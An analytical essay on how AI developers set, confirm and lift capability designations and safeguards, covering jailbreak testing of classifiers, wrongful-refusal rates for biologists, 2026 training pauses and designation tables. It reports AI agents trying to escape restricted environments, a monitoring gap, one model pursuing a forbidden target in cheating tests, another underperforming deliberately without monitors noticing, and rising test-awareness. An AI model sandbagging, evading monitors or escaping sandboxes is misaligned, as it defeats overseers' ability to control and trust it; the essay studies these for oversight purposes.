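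If the classifier adds 50 per cent to the compute used by each exchange it checks, and a lightweight detector sends it 2 per cent of traffic, the classifier adds only 1 per cent to total compute. Wrongful refusals also fall, because the detector can be oversensitive without blocking anybody. But the pair misses any attack that the detector misses, so the approach works well only if the detector is very hard to fool. If the detector flags 99 per cent of attacks and the classifier catches 99 per cent of those, the pair catches about 98 per cent, slightly fewer than the classifier would catch alone.

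An average rate of wrongful refusals can hide their concentration in one group of users. If biologists make one request in a hundred and receive all the wrongful refusals, an average rate of 0.38 per cent means that 38 per cent of their requests are wrongly refused. At 0.05 per cent, the figure is 5 per cent. This is the extreme case, but because of this possibility, a company that wants to demonstrate a lighter burden should publish the refusal rate for biologists separately.

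### Whether the lighter filter protects as well

Anthropic's figures are strong evidence that the new filter is cheaper and more precise, but weaker evidence that it is equally hard to beat. If testers found universal jailbreaks in the new version at the old version's rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. If the new version were twice as easy to beat, that chance would still be 40 per cent. To rule out a doubling with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to work for about 5,500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

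Even this is generous, because the old rate is based on a single success and the two groups of attackers differed in skill and in what they tried to extract. In a fair comparison, the same testers would spend equal time attacking each filter without knowing which one it was. The developer would also publish in advance the largest loss of protection it would accept, as in an uplift trial meant to support a withdrawal.

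The developer can also compare the two filters on real traffic. It runs the new filter silently while the old one continues to block, and people then review the exchanges on which the two disagree. If nearly everything that only the old filter blocked is harmless, the new one is more precise. This comparison reveals little about rare attacks, though, because a month of ordinary traffic may not contain any serious ones. The developer therefore also has to plant some.

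Both filters must also check for the same threats. A classifier that stopped checking for chemical weapons would refuse fewer chemists and could keep a perfect record against biological jailbreaks, so its published figures would look better overall.

Developers usually layer their safeguards, so an improvement in one layer could justify lightening another. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an outside filter stopped 90 per cent of the attacks that Sol failed to refuse, about 4 per cent of all attacks would succeed. With Astra, a filter that stopped only 52 per cent of the remaining attacks would give the same result. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but the few attacks that get past a model's training are likely to be the cleverest, and may also get past the filter.

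OpenAI made no such trade when it prepared Astra for release after designating it "Critical" in cybersecurity. It strengthened the other layers too, and said it expected the safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. It plans to keep calibrating them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Most safeguards don't come with a stated intention to relax them. However, OpenAI named no error rate or test result that would trigger the change, so users whose legitimate work is blocked can't tell how long they will have to wait.

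### Exemptions for vetted users

A developer can also leave the filter unchanged and exempt people who have a good reason to ask questions that look dangerous. Anthropic has offered vetted organisations exemptions from some of its biological blocking since it launched the classifiers. In 2025, OpenAI announced a similar programme for life-science researchers in its GPT-5 system card.

Exemptions matter even more in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit. OpenAI's plan for Astra has several tiers of access, and the designation applies to the model in all of them. Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests, while ordinary users get the standard safeguards. A small group of testers gets advanced cyber capabilities first, and OpenAI then expands access through Daybreak Blue, a programme meant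 for defensive work.

A developer can apply the decision rule to one group of users at a time. In the earlier example, safeguards on a model that is 20 per cent likely to be dangerous prevent $100 million of expected harm a year and cost $10 million. Suppose vetted biologists account for 1 per cent of the risk and bear 40 per cent of the cost. Filtering them prevents $1 million of expected harm and costs $4 million, so the developer should exempt them. If the model is certainly dangerous, filtering them prevents $5 million of harm, which is more than it costs, so the developer should not exempt them. A developer may therefore have to narrow its exemptions if later evidence confirms a precautionary designation, even if nothing about the exempted people has changed.

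The share of the risk that comes from vetted users is hard to estimate. They are few and identifiable, but they are also best able to use the answers. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, came from a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any credential check. Attackers can also steal a vetted user's account. These are good reasons to exempt vetted users only from the blocks that obstruct their work and to keep monitoring what they do.

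A company could test its vetting the way it tests its filters. Testers would apply with false credentials or try to use a genuine researcher's account, and the company would publish how many got in. Without such a test, a low number of abuse reports from exempted users is hard to interpret, just as a year with few reported incidents is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

### The pauses of 2026

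Filters and exemptions reduce the burden on users. In 2026, companies also restricted themselves by stopping training runs and internal uses of their own models. Most of these restrictions have ended, and they are the best available evidence of how a developer decides that its safeguards are good enough to resume.

The first involved a model that OpenAI had trained for long-running tasks and let some staff use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access. Before partly restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

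After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it slowed work on Astra. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

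OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. On 18 August it wrote that it was using smaller runs to assess how the model behaved, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Ten days later it restarted the run, and on 1 September it explained that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

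The stated condition for the restart included evidence of alignment, and OpenAI did publish some. In a simulated test with tempting ways to cheat, Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after a forbidden target in 56 per cent of attempts, and Astra never did. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, and good behaviour in one version is only indirect evidence about its successor. OpenAI also didn't publish what result would have kept the run on hold, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

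The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, but the company did not announce that it had ended until 23 October. When OpenAI mentioned the pause again at the end of November, TechCrunch asked whether it was still in force, according to the Greek technology news site Infocom.

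The evidence for resuming came from OpenAI's own tests, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and partly succeeded. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's conclusion that its agents had no easy way of getting online without the monitors noticing. That conclusion does not rule out routes that would take an agent some effort. A test that finds real flaws is more credible than one that finds none, because it shows that the testers were trying. However, neither newspaper mentions a second round of attacks after the repairs, which would have been the most direct evidence that the repairs worked.

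METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, had carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, but for another purpose. On 22 October they reported that they had found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

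| What OpenAI restricted | Condition for ending it | Evidence offered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a long-running model (before 20 July) | Described afterwards as new evaluations, monitoring and user controls | The company's account of those changes | None named |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release (two weeks) | Harden and attack-test the research environments and extend monitoring | The company's account of its new controls | None named |
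| Largest planned training run (until 28 August) | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment | New requirements in place, and Astra's behaviour in tests | None named |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models (until 1 October) | Confidence in additional safeguards | Attacks by its own AI agents, then repairs | None named for the decision |

Anthropic also imposed restrictions on itself. In August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Later in the year it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on its next frontier models by at least six weeks. According to Infocom, Anthropic said it made that decision independently of any safety incident. A delay of fixed length has the clearest end condition, because anyone can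 check whether the time has passed. But the delay can end before the safeguards are ready, so the company still needs a separate reason to think that going ahead is safe.

### Whether a list of safeguards gives a clearer exit

These restrictions ended within weeks, while no developer appears to have withdrawn a precautionary designation in more than a year. One explanation is that a company can complete a list of safeguards through its own work, but to withdraw a designation it has to find that the model lacks the capability in question, and it may find the opposite.

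OpenAI's research clusters come closest to the ideal. In August, OpenAI wrote that many workloads would stay paused until staff had fully moved them to environments that met the new security standard. An inspector could check whether each workload had moved, and whether each run covered by OpenAI's new monitoring rule is monitored.

The company's rule for alarms also has a definite end. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, three teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Like a precautionary designation, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but the question is small enough to answer the same day.

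Other items on OpenAI's list are much harder to verify. "More evidence of alignment" doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and "confidence in additional safeguards" describes the company's state of mind. Deciding whether a model is aligned enough is at least as difficult as deciding whether it can help a novice make a weapon. A restriction with such an item on its list has the same problem as a designation, and the problem may be worse because the capability thresholds are at least published.

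A completed list also shows only that the company did what it planned. The list might have omitted something, and the people who wrote it had already underestimated the danger once. A capability designation has an advantage here because it ends only after a finding about the danger itself, however long that takes.

Cost also explains the difference in speed. A halted training run costs a frontier company a great deal of money every day, so its staff have a strong reason to finish quickly. Classifiers that add 1 per cent to the computing bill create no such pressure. If companies had attached a long list of safeguards to something cheap, they might have been slow to complete it. When the pauses ended, permanent requirements such as the new monitoring replaced them. OpenAI lifted the halt but kept the restrictions it had built in the meantime, and it has not said when those would end.

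So the claim holds only for restrictions whose conditions are concrete and published before the work begins. None of OpenAI's pauses fully met that description. The company could easily have published the list in August, marked off each item as it was completed, and asked METR or Redwood, which already knew its systems, to confirm the most important ones.

### OpenAI's proposal for adjustable limits

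On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt limits that can loosen. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, puts forward the principles that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold.

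They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding, but that the limits should be able to move as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman wrote in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that the limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases". In the terms used for designations, this would be a redefinition agreed in advance, in which the threshold moves for every model and the developers have already said what kind of reason could move it.

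A threshold of this kind needs a unit. OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, and one that gives each a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. People Matters, an Indian business publication, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November. The company has begun to publish its own scores.

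The measure is attractive for setting limits because it is a single number that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a virology protocol. But Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI also calculates its scores with internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

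The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing, because OpenAI finds that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. This is the most useful part of the proposal for anyone who wants clear conditions for lifting restrictions. A company could plant examples of forbidden behaviour, measure the share its monitors catch, and hold back the next model until that share is high enough. OpenAI did something close to this in September, when it had its own agents look for ways past its defences. Under the proposal, it would presumably have to show the results to someone else before continuing.

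Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories comply or what would happen if one didn't. Altman described it as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026).

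A limit that rises only when a developer produces evidence is still a limit, in the way that a speed limit for trains can rise when the track improves. But somebody has to be able to refuse an increase, and the proposal in Altman's post gives nobody that power. It also ties increases to "confidence", which can grow because the evidence is better or simply because nothing has gone wrong lately. The post mentions only increases, but a serious scheme would also need rules for lowering a limit, for instance when a new model proves harder to monitor than the last.

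Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a competing answer a few hours earlier. He set out five principles for a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick but argued that self-regulation isn't enough. According to Diario TI, the main difference is whether the laboratories decide by agreement or the state decides by law.

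Every restriction that OpenAI lifted in 2026 ended when the company was satisfied by evidence it had gathered itself. If several companies shared limits without an outside judge, they would likewise decide for themselves when to loosen them, and each would have an interest in raising the limit. Amodei's version would be slower, and officials would have the difficult task of deciding when a safeguard is good enough, which the companies have not yet managed to define in advance for themselves.

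## Whether designations rise with each model generation

OpenAI ended most of its 2026 restrictions within weeks, but it doesn't appear to have lowered any model's capability level when it did so. From outside, designations look like a ratchet, a process that moves up easily and down rarely or never. People who use that word could be making any of these claims:

- Levels rise because the models improve.
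- A developer never withdraws a level that it has given to a model.
- A developer passes a model's level on to its successors without fresh proof that they have reached it.

If only the claim about improvement is true, the system is working as intended, since designations are supposed to rise with the danger. If either of the other claims is true, designations can stop matching what the models can do.

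### The decisions so far

The table lists the main designation decisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published between May 2025 and November 2026, but omits many smaller releases. It includes decisions not to designate a model, because a list of designations alone would almost inevitably show a rise. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's current thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, respectively, and CB-1 replaced CBRN-3. AI R&D-4 was Anthropic's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

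| Date | Model | Domain | Level in question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Known weapons | CBRN-3 | Precautionary |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Known weapons | CBRN-3 | Not designated |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Known weapons | CBRN-3 | Precautionary |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Biology, cybersecurity | High | Ruled out |
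| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Known weapons | CBRN-3 | Not designated |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cybersecurity | Critical level 1 | Below it, but alert reached |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High | Precautionary |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | AI R&D-4 | Ruled out, with difficulty |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | Critical level 1 | Below it, but alert reached |
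| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Novel weapons | CB-2 | Ruled out |
| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity | High | Assessed as High, not Critical |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Precautionary |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Confirmed |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Known weapons | CB-1 | Judged to have reached it |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Novel weapons | CB-2 | Ruled out, with some uncertainty |
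| 3 September 2026 | Astra | Biology and chemistry | High | Precautionary; Critical ruled out |
| 3 September 2026 | Astra | AI self-improvement | High | Ruled out |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Known and novel weapons | CB-1, CB-2 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Cybersecurity, biology | Critical level 1 | Google can't rule out that it is approaching the level |
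| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Cybersecurity | Critical | Rated Critical |

Astra's cybersecurity rows are the only ones in which a developer published a provisional finding and then a final one about the same model.

### Levels that rose and levels that stayed

OpenAI's cybersecurity designations have clearly risen. The company made its first "High" designation in February 2026 and its first "Critical" one seven months later. When OpenAI wrote the current "Critical" threshold in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said it sounded extremely high. Astra crossed that threshold less than a year and a half later.

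OpenAI's capability designation for biology has not changed since July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the "Critical" level. Three of the tests are new and use unpublished laboratory data, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Astra passed none of them.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra (best result) | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells will package correctly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
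| Predicting how mutations change a human protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | – | 12.58 | 9.40 |

On the protein test, Astra covered a third of the distance between Sol's score and the threshold. It made no progress on the virus shells, though it had moved up a whole level in cybersecurity. The thresholds are inexact, since OpenAI set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts and admits that choosing them was difficult. But no plausible adjustment to them would turn the protein and virus-shell results into a higher designation.

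Anthropic's most capable models have stayed at the threshold for known weapons since May 2025, and the company has ruled out the next threshold for each of them. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Anthropic has become more certain about the lower threshold, however. In 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. By September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 capabilities. Mythos 5.1 is a much stronger model, so this finding is not evidence that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold in 2025.

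Levels could also rise if models don't improve, because evidence of safety is getting harder to collect. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often said they suspected they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* also describes much higher awareness of evaluations in Google's newest model, though he finds it unclear how much this affects the results.

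OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing, at least when testers pushed it to evade them. Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol in ordinary alignment tests, so the finding is stronger evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. Still, a developer that trusts low scores less with each generation will have to say "cannot rule out" more often, even about a model no more capable than the last.

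### How OpenAI confirmed Astra's level

A model qualifies as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish given only a general goal.

OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule this out for Astra. It had only a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments. It announced the finding the next day and confirmed it 25 days later.

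OpenAI described the additional evidence on 1 September. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have read about these flaws in training, since they were public, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found and exploited two unreported flaws.

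Human experts then directed tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a complete attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are impressive but fall a little short of the definition. The threshold requires a model to succeed against "many" systems without human intervention, but the announcement describes successes against a handful, and experts led some of the tests. OpenAI may well have had more evidence than it announced, and inferring the rest seems reasonable. But the same inference would not be accepted for failures. If Astra had failed against one browser and one operating system, OpenAI could not have concluded that it would fail against most others.

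The confirmation came quickly largely because it concerned cybersecurity, where testers can have a model carry out the dangerous task itself on machines they control, and a working attack settles the question. In biology, testers have to rely on quizzes and harmless substitutes, which is why Anthropic's question about Opus 4 could stay open for more than a year. Direct testing should also help a developer that wants to clear a model. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI designated as a precaution in February, would be much easier to reassess than ChatGPT agent.

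### The rule to halt development

Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" model needs safeguards before release, but a "Critical" one also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", as OpenAI wrote in 2025. OpenAI had also promised to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it had specified suitable safeguards. When Astra raised the question, the framework did not yet specify them, so there was no published list of the safeguards that would let development resume.

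On 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. On 18 August it reported that some of Astra's training and evaluation already met them. On 1 September it confirmed the "Critical" level and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards strong enough for release.

OpenAI arguably kept its promise, because it began specifying the safeguards on the day it announced the doubt. Alternatively, the promise may never have applied, because "cannot rule out" is not the same as "reached", and the safeguards existed by the time OpenAI found that Astra had reached the level. The second reading is more troubling because, under it, a company has a reason to stay at "cannot rule out" while work continues. OpenAI didn't stay there long, and in the meantime it took substantial precautions,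 including monitoring every use of Astra with tools.

The sequence suggests that developers announce levels once they have the necessary protections ready. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 protections before it released Opus 4, and OpenAI confirmed Astra's level once it thought it could defend the model. This is good planning, but it makes the date of a designation a poor guide to when a model became dangerous.

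### Google's early warnings

Google's alerts are forecasts that later tests can check. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind defined an alert as a warning that a model may reach a critical capability level before the company's next evaluations.

Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity in November 2025, so Google ran additional cybersecurity tests on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas, a site that quotes and analyses companies' policy documents. Google's model card, as excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, reports that the new model was more capable in cybersecurity than Gemini 3 Pro. It also reached the alert threshold, but it did not give attackers as much help as the critical level requires.

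Google found both models below the critical level but cleared neither of the alert. The forecast about Gemini 3 Pro was early by at least one model, but Google kept its protective measures in place, consistent with its stated approach. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level, so they don't depend on a designation and remain in place when a model is found to be below the level.

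In October 2026 Google's language changed with Gemini 4 Argon. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the first critical levels for cybersecurity and biological information. Mowshowitz describes this as potentially crossing key thresholds, but Google said only that the model might be getting close to them.

The claim that a model might be approaching a threshold is almost impossible to disprove, because it could be made about any strong new model and no test score would show that it was wrong. Google was probably right to add mitigations in response to the warning, but a developer that describes its doubts this way has not said what finding would resolve them.

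Google's tracked capability levels have the same problem built into their definitions. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when nobody can rule out that it significantly undermines human control. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this definition notably vague and finds it unclear which tests Google would use. A precautionary designation at this level can't later turn out to be right or wrong, as it can with most thresholds, because failing to rule the danger out is all it takes to reach the level. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching this level either.

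The same critique notes that Google's tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that the framework doesn't explain the difference in practice. Google could therefore move a model from the critical level to the tracked one without a new test, by deciding that the harm was only significant. That judgement would be hard to contest, because Google called its estimates of harm highly uncertain in its report on Gemini 3 Pro.

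### The AI research threshold

Anthropic handled a similar doubt very differently in AI R&D, a domain close to its own work. At the end of 2025, the company already had difficulty confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubt grew with Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic still judged that model to be below the threshold.

The rule that had led Anthropic to designate Opus 4 as a precaution was still in force for Opus 4.6, but the company relied on its own judgement and published a sabotage risk report instead of designating the model.

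Readers lost little in practice from the lack of a designation, because the report covered much of what one would have required. Both deal with a model that pursues aims of its own. But the two cases show that "cannot confidently rule out" doesn't always lead to a designation, even at one company under one policy.

Anthropic published the sabotage report on 10 February. Its new policy took effect two weeks later. The policy replaced the question about entry-level researchers with one about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity.

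A company could reach the productivity version of the threshold long before the progress version. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' output multiplied by computing power. Doubling researchers' output would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1.41, and output would have to quadruple to double the pace of progress.

By September 2026 the difficulty had largely gone. Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Outside tests were consistent with this. Opus 5.5 is much more capable than Opus 4.6, but it was easier to clear because the question had changed. Anthropic no longer has to decide whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job.

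Anthropic had never designated a model under AI R&D-4, so rewriting the threshold removed no designation. The rewrite is still the closest thing in the record to a downgrade, because it ended a doubt that the company was struggling to resolve. Anthropic could fairly answer that the pace of progress is closer to the real danger than whether a model can do a junior employee's job, and that it can measure that pace internally. Both points seem partly right, but they would be easier to accept if the Opus 5.5 system card had included a sentence on how the model would have fared under the old wording.

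All three companies currently place their newest models below their thresholds for AI research. OpenAI put Astra below "High" in self-improvement, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although people are delegating some of the work to AI. This is also the domain with no precautionary designation in the table. The companies may have better evidence here because they can watch their own researchers. But they also have the most to lose from a designation that restricts how they build the next model, and the published record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

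### Withdrawals

The table lists no withdrawn designations, but developers may still have withdrawn some. It covers only three companies, and a company can apparently end a designation without announcing it, even under California's law.

The record contains six designations that a developer made because it couldn't rule the level out: Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Opus 4.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and both of Astra's. Only Astra's cybersecurity designation appears to have a published resolution, which suggests that developers rarely settle these questions. That one was settled upward, but a single case is almost no evidence of which way they usually go. Even if developers settled half of them downward, the first would still go up half the time.

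OpenAI's biology designation of Astra is the most clearly open to reversal. In the system card, OpenAI says it is treating the model as "High" as a precaution, and that further laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". This improves on Anthropic's promise about Opus 4 because OpenAI names the kind of evidence that would matter. However, OpenAI doesn't give a date or say what size of effect it would find reassuring.

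A developer can loosen restrictions on a designated model without changing its designation. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to some of its vetted customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for advanced security work. On the same day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, it opened the older, weaker GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it rates "High", to everyone in the programme.

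When Anthropic's classifiers on Fable 5.2 block a biology question, Claude Opus 5 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 does so for cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 also blocks about 40 per cent fewer biology requests and about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 did, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 presumably keep protections of their own, but both are far stronger than the Opus 4 of 2025 and now serve as the safer alternative. A designation can therefore remain formally in place but lose much of its practical effect as developers move their strictest measures to newer models.

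### Whether successors inherit a designation

Smaller models have often not received the higher designations given to larger ones. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 without them. In October 2025 it released Claude Haiku 4.5 without them too, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were running under ASL-3. A few weeks after designating ChatGPT agent, OpenAI decided that gpt-oss-120b did not warrant the same designation, but only after trying to make the model dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 performs close to Opus 4.8 in general but is much less able in cybersecurity than the company's Opus models of the time. Models in the same family therefore don't automatically receive the same level, and general ability alone doesn't determine which level a model receives.

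The exemption may be temporary, though. In February 2026, Sonnet 4 was still the most capable Anthropic model running under ASL-2 protections alone. Every more capable model released since May 2025 had received stronger protections, including Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to the same mid-sized line.

OpenAI's biology tests allow a rough check of whether the flagship models' results would have led to a designation if no earlier model had one. OpenAI judged o3 to be below "High" although, as METR noted, it had beaten the expert baseline on every test but the one on protocols. Astra also beat the baseline on every test but that one, and OpenAI treats it as "High".

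| Test for the "High" level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

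The comparison isn't exact. OpenAI may have changed the tests or the baselines since it assessed o3, Astra may have passed by wider margins, and the company also considered red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies. But OpenAI ought to explain why it designated Astra and not o3 on the same pattern of passes and failures. An obvious explanation is that by 2026 it had been treating its leading models as "High" for over a year, and Astra would have needed unusually reassuring results to be an exception.

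The last column adds to the difficulty. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a refusal might hide a correct answer. It therefore counts each refusal as a success to get a cautious upper limit. On the third test, Astra refused or sidestepped about 16 of the 60 questions, and it would have failed without this adjustment. As OpenAI trains its models to refuse more, the upper limit rises even if the models know no more, which makes a designation harder to remove.

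For its "Critical" tests, OpenAI measured ability directly by using a version of Astra trained to answer everything. Doing the same for the "High" tests would give a measurement instead of an upper limit. OpenAI is also considering retiring the third and fourth tests because they may have become too easy to show differences between models. If it does, the two remaining tests will conflict, with one result above the threshold and one below, and the laboratory studies will matter even more.

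In cybersecurity, newer models have provided new evidence of their capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model built to find and test security flaws, which the company rated "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. 588 of those kernel flaws were previously unknown. These results justify the rating without relying on Astra's designation.

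A developer can carry safeguards over to a new model even after deciding against the designation. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but kept the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5, which block most biology research tasks. Three weeks later it also applied them to Opus 5.5. This was cautious and probably sensible, given Anthropic's uncertainty about CB-2. But it leaves biologists under restrictions that no designation explains, and a finding that Fable 5.1 is below CB-2 can't lift them because Anthropic has already made it.

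Google's treatment of Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better way to take a model's history into account. Because of its predecessor's alert, Google tested the new model more thoroughly, and the result could have gone either way. A predecessor's designation is good evidence that its successor may be dangerous, so it should lead to extra testing of the new model, with the predecessor's safeguards in place until the results are in.
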